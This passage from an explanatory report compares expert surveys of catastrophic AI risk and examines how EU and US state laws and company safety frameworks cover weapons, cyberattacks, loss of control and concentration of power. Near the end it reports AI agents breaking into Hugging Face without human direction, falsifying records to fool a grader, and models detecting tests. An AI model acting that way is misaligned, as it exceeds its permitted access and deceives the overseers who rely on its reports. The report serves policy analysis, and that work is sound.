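Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the outcomes are probably correlated and they did not ask experts about the combined probability. For example, treating the 18 risks as independent, at exactly 10% each, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

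The experts also rated who was most exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose AI. A developer that delays a product to make it safer bears the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

### Why environmental harm stays above 10%

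Even with pragmatic mitigations, five risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment. The inclusion of environmental harm is surprising because it is not among the five most severe risks.

Environmental harm stays on the list because experts expected mitigation to reduce it less. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives it a business-as-usual figure of 17%, about the same as for misalignment. With mitigation, the figure fell by 8 percentage points for misalignment but only 5 for environmental harm.

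Saeri and colleagues suggest three reasons why mitigation might help some risks more than others. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, they may know of work already under way, or the risks may start higher and so have further to fall. The last reason cannot explain this case, because both risks started at about 17%. One expert commented that large models and data centres would keep consuming energy and straining resources. Power stations and grid connections take years to build, whereas an AI company can change how it trains its next model within months, so five years may be too short for mitigation to make much difference.

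However, this figure is less reliable than the others. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, the fewest for any risk, while 125 claimed expertise in misalignment. With so few ratings, a handful of high answers could have produced the 12% average. For example, 30 answers of 5% and four of 65% would give the same result. Data centres' carbon emissions also could not do enough harm within five years to justify such a high figure.

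Experts disagreed sharply about misalignment too. Some wrote that current AI has no goals of its own and that any harm comes from human values built into the model. Others thought a disaster was unlikely but would develop very quickly if it began. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks like this, which have no historical record, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime. An average of 9% or 17% may therefore be far from most experts' views.

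### Severity and "top concerns"

All 272 experts could also name up to three risks that most concerned them over the next five years, including risks outside their specialism.

| Risk | Share of experts naming it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

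Only slightly more than a quarter of the experts picked the most popular risk, about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three risks at random.

Two of these five risks concern damage to public knowledge, and neither is among the five most severe. The largest gap is for overreliance on AI, which came eighth among top concerns but 20th by severity. The question about concern did not mention catastrophe, so an expert who thinks millions of people will become too dependent on chatbots, but few will die as a result, could reasonably name overreliance as a top concern and still rate its severity low. Experts may also have named risks outside their own field because they had recently heard a lot about them.

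The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts about the future of AI and found a different set of top concerns, including disruption of the labour market, democratic backsliding and "regulatory capture", in which AI companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. Almost 70% expected leading AI companies to be the most powerful non-state organisations by 2035. These answers all concern societal disruption, but Saeri and colleagues' list spreads that route over several entries, which makes the two hard to compare.

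### Earlier surveys and the forecasting tournament

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. One question asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios for the next 30 years deserved, according to the Time article *Katja Grace*. The share answering "substantial" or "extreme" was 86% for AI making it easy to spread false information and 79% for the manipulation of public opinion. It was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people.

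None of these percentages is a probability of disaster. A researcher might think that fake videos are certain to spread but will kill few people, and that an engineered virus is unlikely but could kill millions, and consider both worthy of extreme concern.

Respondents to the survey also answered separate questions about extinction. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

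AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives figures from a December 2024 survey, probably the same one. A quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. The median was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, but a small change in the question could account for the difference.

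In "Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios" (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked specialists to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how it had probably happened. The 75 respondents, out of 135 people invited, worked on AI safety or governance. The choices included a single superintelligent system taking over, a gradual loss of human influence, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The specialists disagreed considerably about which was most likely, had little confidence in their own answers, and gave substantial weight to scenarios not on the list.

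In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent months debating the risks from AI and other dangers. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, while AI specialists gave it 12%. For extinction, the figures were about 0.4% and 3%. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4%. The specialists' estimates gave the opposite order, with nuclear specialists putting the nuclear risk at 8%, below the AI specialists' 12% for AI.

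| Survey | Who answered | Period | What they judged | Top items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI risk | 5 years | Severity, including the chance of over 1 million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses or an equivalent | Dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; competitive dynamics |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 30 years | How much concern a scenario deserves | False information; manipulation of public opinion |
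| Clarke and colleagues | 75 specialists in AI safety and governance | Not applicable | Likely cause, assuming an existential catastrophe | No clear leader |
| The tournament, superforecasters | 89 people with good forecasting records | To 2100 | Chance of over 10% of people dying within five years | Nuclear weapons; AI |
| The tournament, specialists | 80 experts, mostly on particular risks | To 2100 | The same | AI; nuclear weapons |

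### How the question changes the answer

If the Delphi study's 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities applied to every five-year period until 2100, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 97%. AI specialists in the tournament put it at 12%. The tournament's much higher threshold for a catastrophe could explain most of the gap, even if the two groups agreed about AI.

The length of the period can also affect the order. Over five years, experts mainly consider what present systems and their immediate successors could do, which moves cyberattacks and false information up the ranking. A century leaves time for AI to take over most of the economy or escape human control. In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discussed the risk for about two months. Much of their dispute was about timing. At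 the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. For a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the medians were 40% and 30%.

Another difference is that Saeri and colleagues report means, whereas AI Impacts and the tournament usually report medians. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. The gap was similar in the 2023 survey, where the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. A few very high estimates can raise a mean substantially, though they may still contain useful information.

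The Delphi study rates each risk by its worst kind of harm, which favours broad categories. Suppose a risk has an independent 2% chance of being catastrophic in each of the ten kinds of harm. Its chance of being catastrophic in at least one of them is then about 18%. Grouping several dangers together has a similar effect. If Saeri and colleagues had split the weapons category into pathogens, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, each part might have ranked below power centralisation.

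Ordinary harm can also add up to a "catastrophe" on this scale. One expert thought it would be hard, even with mitigations, to keep the cost of discrimination by AI under 20 billion dollars a year. At that rate, losses would reach 100 billion dollars in five years, enough for the highest level if experts counted cumulative losses. That would be serious, but few people have it in mind when they read about a catastrophic risk from AI.

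Another expert asked whether to count all the harm AI does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The expert's example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance might not cover, abandoning the formula could save fewer people than the number who die because of it. Saeri and colleagues did not specify in their question which harm to count.

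Despite these differences, weapons rank near the top in the Delphi study for severity, chance of catastrophe and top concerns, and nearly three-quarters of AI Impacts' respondents thought a scenario in which dangerous groups make powerful tools deserved serious concern. The use of AI to concentrate power ranks almost as high. The rankings of misalignment and environmental harm are much less certain because they depend heavily on the period, the measure and the respondents.

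### Who chooses to answer

People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about its dangers. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) took part. Other participants nominated themselves. Nearly 80% of the experts were from Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked for a leading AI company.

About 15% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 responded. To see how much the missing replies could matter, suppose AI Impacts invites 1,000 researchers, 150 reply, and 60 of those (40%) give extinction at least a 10% chance. The true share among all 1,000 would be only 6% if none of the other 850 agreed, and 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the replies alone aren't enough to determine the true share.

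Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate its methods because of misunderstandings. The 2023 survey paid participants and revealed little about its subject in the invitations, so that researchers worried about AI would have no special reason to reply. These precautions are sensible, although a researcher who recognised the name AI Impacts could still have guessed the subject.

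Another problem with the Delphi study is that experts rated only risks in their own fields. People who have spent years on biological weapons know more about them, which makes their ratings more informative. But they probably chose the subject because they thought it important, so they may also be more worried about it than other experts are. This would matter less for the ranking if it raised the ratings of every risk equally, but there is no reason to assume that it does.

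Knowing less about the arguments can also distort an expert's answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many skilled researchers had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in the argument about loss of control. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may go and learn them, and the survey cannot show which.

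### Whether anyone can forecast this

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that newspapers turned AI Impacts' 2023 survey results into headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part, objected that the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. An answer of 5% looks equally precise whether the respondent imagined a virus, a nuclear war or nothing in particular.

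Grace told the magazine that people are interested in what AI researchers think about these questions and that researchers have an important role. That is a good reason to ask researchers for their opinions, but it does not answer van Erven's complaint about treating the result as a measurement. The survey paper concedes that its respondents have no known special skill at forecasting.

The survey's own results are evidence that wording affects the answers. When AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that people's inability to control AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, the median answer was 10%. The median was only 5% for the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, which should be at least as likely because it includes loss of control. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect a 50% chance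 that every occupation could be fully automated until 2116. The two questions differ, but they are too similar for a 69-year gap to make much sense.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, makes a broader objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She argues that scientific claims must be open to disproof and that predictions of extinction are not. Her objection applies less to forecasts over shorter periods. The Delphi study's figures imply that, under business as usual, an average of at least two of the 24 risks will have caused a catastrophe by late 2030. If none has, that will be a reason to trust the experts' probabilities less, though not proof that they were wrong, because the risks are connected and governments may have acted in time.

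One reason to trust superforecasters over experts is their record of accuracy, though it comes mostly from questions about the next few months or years. Another is that experts have often overestimated the chance of extreme events. But when the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's early predictions in 2025, superforecasters had done no better overall than the experts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' low estimate of the danger, though predicting progress in mathematics is different from predicting a catastrophe.

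Expert surveys also go out of date quickly. One participant in the Delphi study supported a high rating by predicting that, by 2030, AI might complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. In 2026, two of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were already within or above that range, although METR did not consider any of them reliable. The experts gave their final answers eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They might now rate misalignment or dangerous capabilities higher, or the small amount of harm might reassure them.

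Hanania concludes that outsiders have no expert consensus to follow. One reader of the essay replied that people should respond in much the same way to a 2% chance of extinction as to a 17% chance, by greatly reducing it. Another pointed out that forecasters who give a low number may be assuming that governments will regulate AI, in which case the low number is not an argument against regulation. Saeri and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking experts about two scenarios, one of which assumed no new measures.

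### Extinction and present harms

Some critics think extinction forecasts do the most damage by diverting public attention. In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". On this view, stories about superintelligence make AI companies look powerful and let them present themselves as the experts whom governments need, while officials spend less time on biased algorithms, surveillance and false information. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint. They surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers because they think a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and emphasise extreme promises and threats.

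The opposing view is that people can worry about both, and that neglecting an unprecedented danger until it arrives would be reckless. The 2023 survey fits this view, since the same group of researchers considered false information the most worrying scenario and gave extinction a median chance of 5%. Kasirzadeh's accumulative argument also supports worrying about both, because in it present harms such as propaganda and distrust weaken society before the final collapse.

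Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in "Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms" (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

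In 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. About two-thirds of each group were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, but 56% of the public were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. The public was also less optimistic, with 17% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. If experts neglect a present harm that matters to the public, it is more likely to be unemployment than false information. The experts may know something the public doesn't, but they are also less likely than most people to lose their own jobs to AI.

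Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. We cannot infer from this which danger they have in mind, since someone could hold that view because of extinction, unemployment or cyberattacks.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that reading a headline about extinction does not make people less worried about other harms from AI. They are weaker evidence about governments, which have limited staff and money. If a ministry moves 20 of its 100 AI specialists to work on extinction, it has 20 fewer for discrimination, even if everyone there cares about both. But extinction warnings might persuade the government to hire 50 more people, some of whom would work on discrimination. To find out which happens,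 researchers would have to track budgets and staffing over several years, rather than opinions just after people read a headline.

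## Which routes laws and company policies cover

Experts disagree about which AI risks are worst, but governments have already written some of them into law. The European Union (EU) and three American states require, or will soon require, developers of the most advanced models to assess whether a model could escape human control, carry out a cyberattack or help someone build a biological weapon. Neither the EU nor these states have set a comparable rule for ecological harm or concentration of power.

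### The EU's four risks

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for these companies. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that do not sign it must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

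Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, companies must always assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes attacks or accidents with these materials much easier to cause, or much worse.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example on critical infrastructure.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
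- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The drafters selected these risks using three essential characteristics: a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. Six other characteristics count in favour of including a risk: it grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the number of users, happens quickly, sets off further harms, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do disproportionate damage. A pandemic started with AI's help could have all of these.

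Carbon emissions lack the first essential characteristic because they depend on how much computing a model uses, not on what it can do. A mediocre model run for as long on the same computers would cause the same emissions. Concentration of power fits the criteria better. A more capable model could replace more soldiers and officials, a handful of people could benefit, and the result might be very hard to undo.

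The Code mentions both dangers only as examples. Companies must list other risks that might be systemic, and the examples they have to consider include risks to the environment and to democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. Each company then decides which of these risks its model poses. A company that concludes that its model does not threaten to concentrate power has no further duty regarding that risk.

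The Code is stricter about the four listed risks. For each one, a company must define measurable capability levels, including at least one its model has not reached. It may judge any other systemic risk it identifies by another standard if such levels are unsuitable. In either case, it may not release the model until it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

The AI Act addresses energy use mainly through documentation requirements. Providers of general-purpose models must record a model's energy consumption and give the figure to the EU's AI Office on request. If they do not know the figure, they can estimate it from the computing power used. The Act also provides for technical standards on energy-efficient development and voluntary codes on environmental sustainability. It sets no limit on consumption, so a company could use twice as much electricity for its next model and still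 comply if it documented the increase. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to the environment, but emissions that build up over decades are hard to classify as an incident.

### One definition in three states

California's SB 53 (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

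- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. New York did so in an amended version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template.

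The Delphi study defines a catastrophe by a threshold of 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Its death threshold is 20,000 times the states' threshold for casualties, and its damage threshold is 100 times theirs.

The states' thresholds are low, but their conditions exclude many harms. Unemployment and emissions do not qualify because they do not arise from a single incident. Some cyberattacks may not qualify either. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, people still made a few critical decisions during each intrusion. If a court considered that meaningful oversight, a similar attack could cause $2 billion in damage without meeting the definition. The EU's category avoids this gap because it covers models that help human attackers.

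The three state laws and the AI Act also leave weaponisation by national governments largely uncovered. The state laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so they would probably not apply if an AI adviser persuaded a president to order a nuclear strike. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Another exclusion follows the idea of uplift. Information from a model does not count if people could find it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

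OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction, which fits the second kind of conduct on the states' list, but the known harm was far below the threshold. But developers must also report certain "critical safety incidents". One kind involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Some of the agents made false entries in their records, mostly to fool an automatic grader, and it is unclear whether that would count as deceiving the developer.

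The main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this covers five to eight companies. Each must set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and publish and follow a safety framework. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

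A company can break the law by ignoring its own framework, but the state does not decide which capabilities are too dangerous to release. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, the first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

### What the companies track

These laws make the companies' own frameworks more important. Chin notes that leading developers typically test for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum describes the current consensus similarly.

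The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The companies revise these documents often, so the entries apply only to those versions. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company plans extra precautions or a fuller risk assessment.

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
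|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Assessed, but no formal threshold | Threshold |
| AI that automates AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Misalignment and loss of control | Under study, no threshold | Threshold for models with opportunities for serious sabotage | Exploratory thresholds |
| Harmful manipulation | Dropped from the framework in 2025 | None | Threshold |
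| Ecological harm | None | None | None |
| Concentration of power | None | None | None |

Laws and company policies cover weaponisation by small groups most completely. They set no separate threshold for overoptimisation. A model could cheat on every programming test without crossing any of their thresholds, unless it also had abilities or access that would let it evade control or commit sabotage. That is a reasonable standard for catastrophic risk, but the Hugging Face agents' behaviour probably grew out of cheating that training had rewarded. A company that waits for dangerous capabilities may miss the habit of cheating while it is still easy to correct.

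Manipulation is the only form of societal disruption with a threshold, and only Google DeepMind has set one. Anthropic addresses concentration of power in another document, the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which instructs the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This instruction restricts what Claude should do, but it doesn't set a test result that would trigger extra precautions, and it would not stop a government from buying a different model.

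In the study by Saeri and colleagues, five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with mitigation. None of the three companies has a capability threshold for three of these risks: environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment.

### Whether developers can test for the risk

One explanation for these gaps is that a developer can test a model for knowledge of weapons but not for its effect on society. The developer can give the model difficult virology questions, compare its answers with those of experts, and delay the release if the model does too well. No such test could show whether a model will raise unemployment in 2030, because that depends on which employers buy it, what their competitors do and how governments respond.

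The rules support this explanation. The EU's requirement for measurable levels of capability suits virology much better than unemployment. OpenAI states in its framework that it tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A gradual rise in unemployment would be hard to measure by testing a model and would not be instantaneous.

Companies and lawmakers may leave ecological harm off their lists because they are looking for dangers that depend on a model's capabilities. Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain the omission, since an electricity meter records a data centre's consumption far more precisely than any test measures a model's ability to help a terrorist. Other laws also already deal with emissions and electricity. A separate EU directive, for example, requires operators of larger data centres to report their energy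 use.

Loss of control also fits this explanation poorly. The EU and all three states include it, even though models now often detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret. Parts of the danger from concentrated power may be easier to test. A developer could check whether a model would help an official falsify an election, or whether someone had secretly trained it to obey one person. These tests would not measure how much power a government could gain from an obedient model, but tests of biological knowledge have a similar limit, because they do not measure how many people an attack would kill.

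### Who wrote the rules

The other explanation is that AI companies shaped the rules to suit themselves. They published their frameworks first, and California's legislators then required such frameworks, noting in the law that the major developers had already adopted them as best practice. Companies have reason to prefer these rules, because a limit on electricity use or market share would restrict their whole business, while a threshold for biological weapons affects a small fraction of what their customers want.

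The best evidence of industry influence comes from New York. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the governor's proposed changes to the RAISE Act as a complete rewrite, made at the behest of powerful AI developers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. The compromise used much of California's text but kept several of the legislators' provisions. It dropped the ban, in the bill legislators originally passed, on companies releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

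However, this shows that companies weakened the duties, not that they removed any routes from the list. The original bill also covered weapons and crimes that a model commits by itself, and it did not mention ecological harm or concentrated power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the original threshold was 100 casualties, so the rewrite halved the number needed for a catastrophe. California's legislators had made the same change to SB 53, since an earlier draft, summarised by the California State Assembly, also had a threshold of 100.

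The EU's Code is stronger evidence against the idea that companies chose the categories. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting and took comments from companies, civil society and other experts. Their list was similar, with manipulation added. But an early draft had also listed large-scale discrimination, which the final version mentions only as an example. Lobbying might explain that change, or the difficulty of defining a capability that leads to discrimination might.

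People can influence which routes a law or policy covers without lobbying. Yoshua Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and was one of the chairs who drafted the Code. Researchers who study weapons and loss of control helped develop the field's tests and advised governments about them, so it is unsurprising that similar categories appear in many places. The Code's drafters say they took international approaches into account, and Illinois modelled its law largely on California's and New York's. The agreement between these texts is therefore only weak evidence that each government independently examined the other routes and found them less important.

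Testing seems to better explain why unemployment is left out, while the focus on capabilities and existing environmental law are enough to explain why emissions are. Leaving out concentration of power is harder to excuse on those last two grounds, because the risk grows with a model's capabilities and few existing laws were written for automated armies or police. Developers also have the clearest conflict of interest over this risk, since they would have to assess whether they themselves were becoming too powerful. Drafts and lobbying records could show whether anyone proposed a threshold for it and why the proposal failed.

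### How the lists could change

California's scheduled reviews of its AI law are unlikely to add a route, because they do not have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any necessary updates to the definitions of an advanced model and of the developers covered. New York's new AI office, by contrast, must recommend updates to any part of that state's law, in annual reports that begin in 2028.

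The chairs who drafted the EU's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. A review could move concentration of power from the examples to the list of risks that every company must assess. The present rules would then require companies to define measurable levels of capability for that risk. Companies might start with a model's ability to do the work of police officers, soldiers and officials without human help, because people in those jobs can still refuse a ruler's orders.
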